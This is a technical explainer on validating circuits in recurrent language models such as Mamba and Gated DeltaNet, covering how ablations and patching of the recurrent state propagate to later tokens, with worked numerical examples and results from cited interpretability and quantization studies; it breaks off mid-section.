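# Validating circuits in recurrent language models: ablation baselines, faithfulness and completeness

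## Recurrent state, circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of this work concerns circuits, which are subsets of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers think are responsible for a given behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. To test such a claim, researchers overwrite some of the model's activations (its internal values) during a run and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They developed these tests on transformers, the architecture of most large language models. Recurrent language models, by contrast, carry a memory from each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next, so a change to that memory can affect everything that follows.

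### The recurrent state

An attention layer in a transformer stores a separate record of every earlier token and reads all of them at each step, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory, called the recurrent state, which it updates once per token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, write that attention does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent model's performance is limited by how well its state compresses the context.

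Mamba belongs to the state space models, a family of recurrent layers with a simple update rule. The same two researchers give the rule in the paper that introduced Mamba-2, Dao and Gu (2024), *Transformers are SSMs*. Leaving out transposes, it is:

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state after that token, and y_t is the output. The decay A_t multiplies the old state. In Mamba its values lie between 0 and 1, so a value near 1 keeps almost all of the old state and a value near 0 clears it. The write B_t x_t is what the token adds to the state. The readout C_t determines which combination of the state's entries reaches the output at token t. Information written early in a text can therefore stay in the state for a long time without affecting any output, until a later readout picks it up.

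A state consisting of a single number illustrates the rule. Suppose the state is 4, and the next token has a decay of 0.5 and a write of 3. The new state is 5. If the token after that has a decay of 0.9 and writes nothing, the state falls to 4.5. Of this, 1.8 comes from the original content and 2.7 from the write, but that split can't be recovered from the final value alone.

A, B and C have subscripts because Mamba computes them from the current input, a property that Gu and Dao call selectivity. Older state space models used the same values at every token. Gu and Dao tested selectivity on a task in which the model must copy tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. The Mamba block reached 56.4% accuracy with fixed parameters and 99.8% with input-dependent ones. Intervening on a token's input to such a layer can therefore change how much of the earlier state the layer keeps, as well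 as what the token adds.

### Mamba, Gated DeltaNet, LSTMs and hybrids

In Mamba-1, the original Mamba, every channel (one coordinate of the layer's internal vector) has its own small state and its own gate, a step size written Δ. As Δ increases, the update goes from preserving the state and ignoring the current input to resetting the state and taking in the input. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case the update becomes h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, where the gate g_t, between 0 and 1, sets the weights on the old state and the new input.

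Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and all channels in a head share a single decay number at each token. Sharing the decay slightly reduces the model's expressive power, which Dao and Gu accept in return for much faster training.

Gated DeltaNet treats the state as a table of associations between keys and values, stored in a matrix S. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write its update as

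S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k_t and v_t are the current token's key and value, α_t is the decay and β_t is the strength of the edit. Before it adds the new value, the layer reads what the state already holds under the key k_t and subtracts some or all of it. For a key of length one, β_t = 1 overwrites the old association completely and β_t = 0 leaves it alone. Mamba-2 only adds, and its old associations fade through decay. In Gated DeltaNet, then, the change that a token makes depends partly on what earlier tokens left behind. A variant, Kimi Delta Attention, lets each key channel decay at its own rate. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from July 2026, on it.

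The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997, also multiplies an old state by a gate and adds a gated write. It computes its gates from its previous output as well as the current token, so the update is nonlinear in the state and the network has to process text one token at a time. The Mamba family's update is linear in the state once the gates are known, so training can process many tokens in parallel.

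Most of the large recurrent models now in use are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with ordinary softmax-attention layers. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the usual reason: attention recalls precise details from earlier in the text, and recurrent layers track a changing state efficiently. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 32 layers for its Qwen3.5-9B, in eight groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids have nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer (Soule and Bergmann, *IBM Granite 4.0*). Falcon-H1 runs the two mechanisms in parallel. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that the 0.5-billion-parameter version has 36 blocks, each with a Mamba-2 path and an attention path that process the same input. An experimenter who disables a block's recurrent path therefore leaves its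 attention path open.

### Inside a Mamba layer

The state update is only one step of what a Mamba layer does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out the order of operations in Mamba-1:

1. Two linear projections turn the layer's input into a main signal and a side signal.
2. A short convolution blends the main signal at each token with the main signal at the few tokens just before it, using separate weights for each channel.
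3. A fixed nonlinear function (SiLU) acts on the result.
4. The layer updates its recurrent state and reads out from it.
5. The output gate multiplies the readout, channel by channel, by a nonlinear function of the side signal.
6. A last projection brings the result back to the model's width, and the layer adds it to the residual stream, the running sum from which later layers take their input.

Information passes from one token to another only in steps 2 and 4. The convolution comes before the state, so a change to its input also reaches the state. The output gate comes after the state and depends only on the current token's side signal, so changing it alters the layer's output at that token but not its state. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) gives the same sequence for Mamba-2, in which the convolution provides a local memory ahead of the longer-lasting one. Mamba-1 derives the decay, write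 and readout parameters from the convolution's output, whereas Mamba-2 moves these projections to the start of the block.

### Circuits and the indirect-object task

To look for a circuit, researchers first describe the model as a graph, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The nodes can be whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, or any of these at a single token position, depending on the level of detail the researcher chooses. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a subgraph, and its complement is the rest of the model. Circuits can be very small. For the task of judging whether one two-digit number is greater than another, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI transformer.

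Researchers define a circuit for a particular behaviour, because they cannot describe what a language model does on every possible input. The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification. One of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's prompts is "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...". To produce the correct next word, "Lucas", a model has to detect which two of the three names are repeated and output the other one. Kevin Wang and colleagues first traced a circuit for a two-name version of this task in GPT-2 Small. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied the task in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters, the smallest Mamba that does it well, with about 96% accuracy on their prompts.

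The two sentences together make a clean prompt, one on which the model shows the behaviour. A corrupted prompt is a near copy with a different correct answer. Replacing "Lucas" with "Martha" keeps the sentence's form but changes the correct answer to "Martha". Three of the five corruption patterns that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use are of this kind; the other two keep the first sentence and change who gives the necklace in the second. Every name in their prompts is a single token, so each activation from a clean prompt has an exact counterpart at the same position in the corrupted prompt.

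The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. In the example, the logit difference is the logit of "Lucas" minus the logit of "Martha". It is positive when the model favours the clean answer and negative when it favours the corrupted one. A difference of 3 means that "Lucas" is about twenty times as probable as "Martha" (e³ ≈ 20).

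Accuracy is a simpler measure than logit difference, but it changes only when the top-ranked answer changes. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B to look up a word in a short dictionary contained in the prompt. Disabling one group of recurrent layers left accuracy at 100% but reduced the average logit difference between the right value and a wrong one from 23.8 to 11.6.

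### Ablation and the two basic tests

Ablation means replacing an activation so that it no longer carries its normal information. The replacement can be zero, the activation's mean over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (resampling). For a resample ablation on the indirect-object task, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs the clean prompt, substituting the stored values at the chosen places. If the logit difference drops, the replaced activations mattered to the choice of name.

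The same technique works on a single connection. Each layer's input is a sum of earlier layers' outputs, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso can subtract layer i's contribution from the input to layer j and add what layer i would have contributed on the corrupted prompt. Every other layer still receives the original output of layer i.

There are two basic ways to test a candidate circuit. One is to keep only the circuit. Conmy and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite every connection outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt, and compare the output with that of the intact model. For the necklace sentence, the connections outside the circuit would carry values from a text about Martha. If the circuit is responsible for the behaviour, the model should still prefer "Lucas". This tests faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit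 works normally.

The other is to remove only the circuit, by ablating its components and letting the complement run as usual. The preference for "Lucas" should then disappear. If much of it survives, something outside the circuit can also produce the answer, and the circuit fails on completeness, the requirement that it contain all the parts that contribute. A circuit can pass the first test and fail this one if the model has a second mechanism that produces the same answer, which an experimenter who only ablates the complement will miss.

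Zeng and colleagues found such a case in the dictionary experiment. They had disabled the group of recurrent layers just before the attention layer where the lookup first appears, setting the group's output to zero at every token. Accuracy did not change because later attention layers compensated. They then tried a transplant, which copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the answer changes accordingly. They used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the group's output at the final token. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model answered the question from the prompt that had supplied the activation. The layers evidently carried the information about which word to look up, even though the model could reach the right answer without them.

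All of these tests assume that an experimenter can replace a component at one place without changing the rest. This is often reasonable for a transformer, because an attention layer stores separate records of "Lucas" and "Lauren", and one can overwrite either alone. A recurrent state summarizes everything before it. By the time the model reaches "gave", a layer's state mixes whatever it has retained of the names, the office and the order of the givers in one set of numbers, so replacing the state replaces all of it. Replacing only what a single token wrote is more selective, but the change then carries into every later state until it decays. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso faced a version of this problem when they wanted to stop a Mamba layer from moving information between tokens. They fed corrupted values into the convolution at every position, and these reached the state as intended. But the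 layer still passed along whatever the clean and corrupted prompts had in common, so the ablation removed only the information that differed between them.

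## How a change to the state reaches later tokens

Replacing a quantity in a recurrent layer at one token changes the layer's state at that token and at later ones. How long the change lasts depends on the layer's decays and on which quantity the experimenter replaces. For a single layer, the update rule h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t determines this exactly.

### Four interventions at one token

Let w_t stand for the write B_t x_t. Applying the rule repeatedly from token s to a later token t gives

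h_t = P h_s + w_t + A_t w_{t-1} + A_t A_{t-1} w_{t-2} + …

where the sum runs back to the write at token s+1, and P = A_t A_{t-1} ⋯ A_{s+1} is the product of all the decays after token s. Whatever the layer retains from tokens 1 to s reaches token t through the single term P h_s.

Suppose the experimenter replaces h_s once with another value, h′_s, and then lets the layer run normally. The replacement doesn't change the later writes, so they cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. The state at token t therefore changes by P(h′_s − h_s), which is the original change shrunk by the product of the decays. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) derives the same result for a layer that begins a text with a non-empty state. The starting state only adds one decaying term to every later state.

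Deleting the write at token s removes only P w_s and leaves the rest of the memory in place. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, did this in RWKV-6, another gated recurrent model, while studying how language models treat software tests in a prompt. At the tokens that mark a test, one layer's state decayed as usual but received no write. Jacopin likens this to cutting every attention link from later tokens back to the marker, but the comparison holds only for that layer, since other layers still record the marker. Jacopin also multiplied the write by factors from 0 to 9. A factor of 0.5 changes the state by half the normal write and a factor of 9 changes it by eight times the normal write, which is 16 times as much. For Python test markers, the shift in the model's predictions was 13 times as large at a factor of 9 as at 0.5.

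Holding the state at a constant c is much more drastic. If the experimenter resets the state to c after every update, the readout at token t is C_t c, whatever the earlier text contained. The layer's output still varies because the readout and the output gate depend on the current token, but the state no longer carries information about earlier tokens. Later writes cannot repair the state, because each reset removes them.

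Replacing only the layer's output at token s does not change the layer's state at any token, because the update rule does not use the output. The new output still enters the residual stream. Higher layers compute their writes and decays from that stream, so their states change from token s onwards.

A change to a layer's state reaches later tokens by two routes. It passes into the layer's own later states, and it alters the layer's output, which higher layers read and carry forward in their own states. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, separate the two routes in Mamba models by calculating how sensitive the last layer is to each state. They calculate this once with every route included and once with only the route through the layer's output at the same token. The second calculation excludes the layer's own later states but still includes effects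 that reach later tokens through higher layers.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the state is one number that starts at zero. At each of tokens 1 to 10, it is multiplied by 0.9 and then a write adds 1. The state at token 10 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51. After token 5 it was 4.10, which five more decays shrink to 2.42. Zeroing the state after token 5 therefore lowers the final value by 2.42, while deleting only the write at token 5 lowers it by 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

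| Intervention | State at token 10, decay 0.9 | State at token 10, decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.51 | 2.00 |
| Zero the state once, after token 5 | 4.10 | 1.94 |
| Delete write 5 | 5.92 | 1.97 |
| Hold the state at zero from token 5 on | 0 | 0 |
| Replace only the output at token 5 | 6.51 | 2.00 |

With a decay of 0.5, almost nothing from the first five tokens remains in the layer's state by token 10, so zeroing them has very little effect. A change takes 7 tokens to fall below 1% of its original size at this decay, and 44 tokens at a decay of 0.9.

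In real layers, channels or heads decay at very different rates. After a replacement, the fast ones soon return to normal while the slow ones still hold the inserted content. If that content came from another prompt, the state temporarily mixes older information from that prompt with recent information from the current one, a combination that neither prompt produces by itself.

### Why the change is linear in Mamba and not in an LSTM

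The later writes cancel only if the replacement does not change the later gates. In Mamba it does not, because the gates depend on the layer's input, not its state. That input comes from lower layers, which a change in this layer cannot affect as long as the text is fixed. Doubling the change that a replacement makes to the state therefore doubles its effect on every later state in the layer, and the effects of two separate changes add.

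This holds for one layer at a time. The layers above receive a changed residual stream and compute different decays from it, so their response need not be proportional to the change. It also fails during text generation if the ablation makes the model choose a different token, because that token changes the input to every layer at the next step, including the ablated one.

Decays between 0 and 1 also prevent a change from growing inside the layer. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, describe this with the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which two nearby runs of a system separate. A positive exponent means the gap grows exponentially. They prove that the exponent is zero or negative for Mamba and Mamba-2 layers, and that the same limit applies to the layers' outputs. However, if the exponent is close to zero, a change can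 still survive for thousands of tokens almost undiminished.

They also ran whole models in reduced numerical precision and compared their scores on a multiple-choice exam with those at full precision. Mamba's accuracy changed by 0.10 percentage points on average in one 16-bit format and 0.48 in another. Pythia transformers, which were trained on the same text, changed by 0.13 and 0.41. Small numerical disturbances harm Mamba about as much as a comparable transformer, but an ablation is usually a far larger disturbance.

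An LSTM's gates take its previous output as input, so a change to the memory at token s alters the gates at token s+1, which then act on the changed memory. Suppose a forget gate is 0.9 when the previous output is high and 0.5 when it is low, and an intervention lowers the state from 4 to 2. If this lowers the output enough to switch the gate to 0.5, the next state is 1.0 instead of 3.6, before any new write. The difference between the original and changed states grows from 2 to 2.6, even though both gate values are below 1. With a fixed gate of 0.9, it would have shrunk to 1.8.

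Halloran and colleagues cite earlier research that uses Lyapunov exponents to determine when LSTMs and other classic recurrent networks become chaotic. So an experimenter cannot predict the later effect of a replacement in an LSTM by multiplying the gates from the clean run, and has to rerun the network from the altered token.

### What the delta rule erases

Gated DeltaNet may look like an exception to the linear rule, because the edit that a token makes depends on what the state already holds under its key. But the key, the value, the decay and the edit strength all come from the layer's input. Let E be the difference between the altered state and the normal one. Subtracting the normal update from the altered update gives

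E_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) E_{t-1}

The new value v_t is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference between them. For a key of length one, the part of the change along the current key is multiplied by α_t(1 − β_t), while the rest is multiplied only by the decay α_t. Suppose a change affects the associations under two perpendicular keys equally, and the next token uses the first key with a decay of 0.9 and an edit strength of 0.8. The part under the first key falls to 18% of its size and the part under the second to 90%.

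A changed association thus lasts until later text overwrites it. For example, if a prompt states a price and later corrects it, and the model uses the same key for both, the correction erases any damage to the memory of the first price. If the text never revisits an association, damage to it fades only through decay.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, derive this equation while looking for ways to store recurrent states in fewer bits, and measure how much the erasure contributes. They replayed the updates of 32 heads, using the keys, values and gates that Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid model, produces on four texts. At step 256 they added a single rounding error to the state and followed it for 7,936 more updates. In a second version, they prevented the erasure from acting on the error by calculating each correction from the undisturbed state, so only the decay could remove it. The total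 squared error in the heads' outputs was 26.8 times as large in the second version for 6-bit rounding, and 18.7 times as large for 8-bit rounding.

The delta rule also makes "deleting a write" ambiguous. The experimenter can cancel the token's whole edit, which keeps the old association under that key in memory, or remove only the new value, in which case the layer still erases the old association. The two procedures leave different states, and the difference propagates to later tokens like any other change to the state.

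### Comparison with the attention cache

An attention layer caches a key and a value for every token. If an experimenter changes the cached value for token s, later tokens don't alter that entry. The change affects each later token in proportion to that token's attention weight on token s, which can be close to zero for a thousand tokens and then large for one. The readout in a Mamba layer can also omit part of the state for a while, but once the decays have removed a change from the state, no later token can recover it.

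Changing the cached key for token s is less straightforward than changing its value. Attention weights sum to one, so a new key also shifts the weights that later tokens give to every other token. The new key still doesn't change the other tokens' cached keys and values in that layer.

In *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) offer a rough comparison from Qwen3.8-27B, which has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. Rounding the attention cache to 8 bits raised the model's prediction loss by 0.008 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) in the first half of a 32,000-token window and by 0.016 in the second half. Rounding the weights and activations to 4 bits raised the loss more in the first half (0.081 nats) than in the second (0.011). The 4-bit rounding also covered the attention and feed-forward layers, so the contrast is suggestive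 but does not isolate the recurrent state.

### Following a name through Mamba-370m

On the indirect-object task, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the model's recurrent state with its value from the corrupted prompt, one layer and one token position at a time. The two prompts are identical up to the changed name, so replacing the state before that point has no effect. In layer 39, replacing the state had an effect at every position from one token after the name up to the last.

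The unrolled formula explains this pattern. In the necklace example, each replacement gives the layer a summary of the text so far with "Martha" in place of "Lucas". The later writes come from the clean prompt, but "Lucas" does not occur again, so nothing restores the name. The pattern also implies that some of the layer's decays are slow enough for a name to last until the end of the prompt.

They then replaced the layer's output in the same way, position by position, and found that only the last position mattered. The layer holds the name in its state through the second half of the prompt, but later layers use its output only when the model has to answer. Ablating the output at "office" would therefore have no effect, even though the state at that token contains the answer.

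The one-token delay comes from the convolution that precedes the state. An earlier layer could have moved the names instead, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested the convolution's inputs separately. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the token after it would already contain the name on reaching layer 39, and replacing that token's own signal would change the answer. If layer 39 moved the name, replacing the signal from the preceding token would change the answer. The results supported layer 39. The write that stores "Lucas" therefore happens at the "and" that follows. An experimenter who deleted the write at "Lucas" itself would leave the name in memory and could wrongly conclude that the state was not needed.

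To find out which layers need to move task-specific information between tokens, the researchers also corrupted convolution inputs, which blocks a layer from passing that information on. They began with all layers blocked, restored the one that raised accuracy most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and every final set included layers 39 and 15. Only 18% of the sets included layer 0, although deleting its entire output badly damages performance. This suggests that in most cases layer 0 contributes by processing each token separately.

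The test is less conclusive for layers that stay blocked. An unblocked early layer can bring two names to the same position, where a later layer can compare them without moving anything itself. Blocking the later layer's convolution then has little effect, even if the comparison is essential.

### How long errors last

Kozyrev and Maiboroda tested the common worry that errors accumulate in a recurrent state. In five layers of Qwen3.8-27B, they ran a clean copy and several disturbed copies of the recurrence on identical inputs for about 32,000 tokens. In one copy, they changed the state once, at token 1,024, by 1% of its size. The table shows how many steps this change took to shrink. The last column gives the layer's average horizon, 1/(1 − α), which is roughly the number of tokens a constant decay α would need to reduce a change to 37% of its original size.

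| Layer | Steps to 37% | Steps to 10% | Average horizon from decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 2,937 | 43,970 |
| 14 | 164 | 2,233 | 1,895 |
| 30 | 281 | 2,270 | 4,156 |
| 46 | 80 | 2,239 | 8,342 |
| 62 | 1,382 | 2,693 | 61,659 |

Kozyrev and Maiboroda attribute the gap between the measured times and the horizons to the delta rule. The gap is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because a few decays very close to 1 dominate the average horizon. The mean decay across these layers was 0.862, which corresponds to a horizon of only about seven tokens. Yao and colleagues' comparison of results with the erasure on and off is better evidence that the delta rule removes errors.

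The table also shows that a change fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In layer 46, most of the change was gone after 80 steps, but a tenth of it remained after more than 2,000. At a constant rate, it would have fallen to a tenth in about 184 steps. We would expect this if some heads lose information quickly and others slowly, and if the text overwrites some keys much sooner than others.

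Intervening at every token adds new changes before the old ones have faded. In the one-number example, an error of size e at each step builds up to e/(1 − a), where a is the decay. That is twice e at a decay of 0.5, ten times e at 0.9, and 10,000 times e at 0.9999. In Kozyrev and Maiboroda's test, rounding everything that feeds the state to 4 bits produced an error of about 13% by token 256. The error was still about 12% at the end because old errors faded about as fast as new ones were added.

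Rounding the stored state itself can be far more harmful. In *DAMP*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored the recurrent states of Qwen3.6-35B as 8-bit integers, rounding them after every generated token. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 85.5% to 18.5%. Part of such a drop could come from the model reading its own mistaken text. Yao and colleagues removed this effect by fixing the text in advance, and the damage still grew. With 6-bit states, the extra loss in Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0.10 nats over the first 256 tokens to 2.10 nats over the last 256 of a 6,144-token stretch.

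The results probably disagree because the errors differ in size. Kozyrev and Maiboroda disturbed the input to each write, so each error was a fraction of one write. Rounding the stored state adds an error in proportion to everything the state has accumulated. With a decay of 0.999 and writes of 1, the state settles near 1,000. If every error has the same sign, a 1% error in each write eventually shifts the state by 10, while a 1% error in the whole state at each token would shift it by 10,000. Real errors partly cancel, but the gap between the two cases remains large. In ablation, overwriting a state at many positions can likewise do far more damage than changing the writes at those positions by the same percentage.

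Heads that decay slowly account for much of the accumulated error. Across the 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-27B, Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between how long a head retains information and how much error it accumulates. Zhang and colleagues found that largely the same heads decay slowly on mathematics, code and general text. An experimenter can therefore predict which heads will carry an intervention's effects furthest by measuring their decay beforehand.

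Small changes to the decay can cause large errors because they affect everything the state already holds and compound with each token. In Kozyrev and Maiboroda's test, random noise of 0.1% on the decays produced a state error of about 22%, whereas noise of 1% on the edit strengths produced only 0.4%. Over 1,000 tokens, a decay of 0.9999 preserves 90% of the old state, while a decay 0.1% lower preserves 33%. An intervention on a layer's input can unintentionally shift the decays in this way.

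### Lost information and unfamiliar states

When researchers say that a state ablation "corrupts later tokens", they may mean that it removes information those tokens use, which is what a circuit test is meant to measure. They may also mean that it gives the state a value it never takes on ordinary text, so that the rest of the model performs badly whether or not it used the missing information.

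The recurrent state holds information that a change to it could remove. Wang and Reid gave Mamba models lists of 80 words and could still recover earlier words from the state at later commas. Recovering a word does not show that the model uses it, and their attempts to redirect the models' answers by exchanging concepts had limited and uneven success.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu describe a case in which only the second effect is possible. At the start of a text, the state is zero, so it contains nothing to remove. When they added random noise to the state at that point, predictions for the first tokens became significantly worse.

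Buitrago Ruiz and Gu mainly study a related failure, in which Mamba models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens often predict badly on much longer ones. In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, so the later states were unlike any that had occurred in training. They propose that this unfamiliarity causes the failure. To test this, they continued training for 500 steps, starting each text from the final state of an unrelated one. The models then handled texts of up to 128,000 tokens, even though their states were larger than before at almost every position, so the size of the states alone had not caused the failure.

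The same paper shows that the two effects are easy to confuse. It introduces a measure called Effective Remembrance, which compares the model's next-token probabilities given the full text with those given only the recent part. In a purely recurrent model, dropping the early text is equivalent to zeroing every layer's state and the convolution's short memory at the cut. For a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model at token 8,192, removing even the first few tokens changed the prediction greatly. This effect became much smaller after the extra training on unfamiliar starting states, which suggests that much of it came from the model's poor handling of long-text states rather than from its use of information in the opening words.

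A large drop in performance after a state ablation is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have lost information or may be failing to process an unfamiliar state. Using a replacement state from a similar prompt helps, since the model can at least reach that state. If the replacement makes the model assign a high probability to "Martha", the original state carried the name. If the model instead assigns similar probabilities to the names, either explanation is still possible.

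## Where in a recurrent layer to intervene

A researcher can test whether a recurrent layer stores the name "Lucas" by replacing the layer's state, removing one token's contribution to that state, holding a gate at a fixed value or suppressing the layer's output. These interventions can give different results on the same layer because each leaves different paths for information through the layer intact.

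| Intervention point | What the experimenter replaces | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Everything the layer has stored up to one token | Does the answer depend on the layer's memory at this token? |
| One token's contribution to a later token | A single term in the later token's readout | Does the later token use what the earlier one wrote in this layer? |
| Timestep or decay gate | How much the layer keeps and writes at a token | Does the layer need to treat this token differently from others? |
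| Layer output | What the layer adds to the residual stream | Does the layer contribute anything at this token, by any route? |
| Group of layers | The same quantity in several layers at once | Do these layers share work that no single one of them does alone? |
| Subspace of the state | Some directions within the state | Does this part of the state hold one item separately from the rest? |

Intervening at two points at once can work worse than intervening at one. Wang and Reid edited Mamba models' activations to make them name a chosen concept. In Mamba-2, their best method edited both the residual stream and the recurrent state, and it put the concept among the model's top five answers in 333 of 335 trials. Exchanging concepts had done so in only 114. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both produced it in none. A failed edit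 is therefore weak evidence that the place edited lacks the information.

### Cutting the link between two tokens

In a Mamba layer, the output at token t is a sum with one term for each token so far. The term for an earlier token s is

C_t A_t A_{t-1} ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s x_s

which is the write at s, shrunk by the later decays and read out at t. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set selected terms of this kind to zero. They adapted the method from attention knockout, which sets the attention weight between two tokens in a transformer to zero.

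A knockout changes the readout at one token and leaves the layer's state unchanged. In the earlier one-number example with a decay of 0.9, the write at token 5 contributes 0.59 to the state at token 10. Knocking out the link from token 5 to token 10 removes that contribution from the readout at token 10 only. The readouts at tokens 9 and 11 still include token 5's contribution, whereas deleting the write would remove it from all three.

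Endy and colleagues used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in the comparison completed correctly. They cut the links from one group of tokens to the final token in a window of nine consecutive layers, moved the window up through the model, and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed.

In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2, cutting the links from the subject ("Beats Music") lowered that probability most in the later middle layers, roughly 70% of the way up. But GPT-2 depended on the relation ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, which mattered little in Mamba.

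In Mamba-1, cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. The researchers traced the rise to the last layer, but it remains unexplained. The answer must already have reached the final position by some other route, and what the last layer normally adds there lowers its probability. Ablating a component can thus improve the score even when the component does nothing to store or retrieve the fact.

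Endy and colleagues also cut the subject's links in only some of each layer's channels. Cutting them in the slowest-decaying third of channels had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This is likely given the unrolled sum, because the subject's term in a fast channel has shrunk close to zero by the final token, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing.

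Window size also affects the results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the 24 layers in the smallest models, which lost much more accuracy than the larger ones. Narrower windows produced smaller effects, but the critical layers appeared in about the same place. Knocking out a single layer can miss a transfer that several layers share, while knocking out a wide window doesn't reveal which of its layers carried the transfer.

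### Why the links leak

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried to cut single links between tokens in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model by subtracting one token's term from the readout at a later token. The model could often still refer to the earlier token when copying text or recalling facts.

The cause is the short convolution ahead of the state. It spans four tokens in this model, so token k's signal also enters the convolution's output at tokens k+1, k+2 and k+3, each of which writes to the state separately. A complete cut would have to remove token k's share of all three later writes. But the convolution's output then passes through the nonlinear SiLU function, so token k has no well-defined share. For example, if two tokens each contribute 1 to the input, SiLU outputs 1.76. Either contribution alone would give 0.73, and two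 of those add up to only 1.46.

A transformer's attention layer has no such step between a token's signal and its cached key and value, so path-specific patching is simpler there. In Mamba, a drop after a knockout is good evidence that information passed through the removed terms, but if there is no drop, the information may still have passed through a neighbouring token's write. Endy and colleagues knew of this difficulty and argue that their simple version is good enough because it reproduces patterns known from transformers.

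The leak can include the information the experimenter wants to remove. An example comes from induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced this behaviour in a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They used path patching, a resample ablation whose effect can spread only along chosen routes.

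They worked backwards from the answer in three steps:

1. They replaced each layer's state just before the second A with its value from a prompt that had a different token in place of B. Layer 17 produced the largest drop in the logit of B. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.
2. They replaced the convolution outputs that feed layer 17's state, one position at a time. Only the token after B had a substantial effect.
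3. They replaced the inputs to the convolution at that token. Corrupting the signal from either A or B had a large effect.

Layer 17 therefore writes A and B together, one token after B. Removing B's own term from the readout would leave that write in place. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-token delay in layer 39 of a larger Mamba. Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" motif and do not know why it arises.

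Path patching worked in this case because the researchers traced the signal back through the layer's stages, from the state to the convolution's output and then to its inputs. They never had to divide one convolution output into contributions from four tokens.

Sen Sharma and colleagues solved the problem with a broader intervention. They set a token's signal before the convolution to its average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which stops the token from sending its own information to any later token through that layer. They tested this on 700 facts, intervening on ten consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer when they intervened in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. The model has 64 layers, so the second drop is close to the 70% depth that Endy and colleagues report.

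Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, reduced the probability by up to half in the early middle layers. Endy and colleagues found that Mamba depends on relation tokens only in later layers. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be right because the first intervention blocks a token's information from every later token and the second blocks it only from the final one. Information about the relation may move between intermediate tokens early on and reach the final token later. The first intervention cannot test this because it also changes the intermediate tokens.

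### Following a fact through the layer's parts

Sen Sharma and colleagues also asked which variables inside a layer matter when the model recalls a fact. They ran the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" and stored its activations. They then ran the same prompt with "Pelé" as the subject, restored one stored activation at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned:

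indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that restoring the activation did nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the answer's probability.

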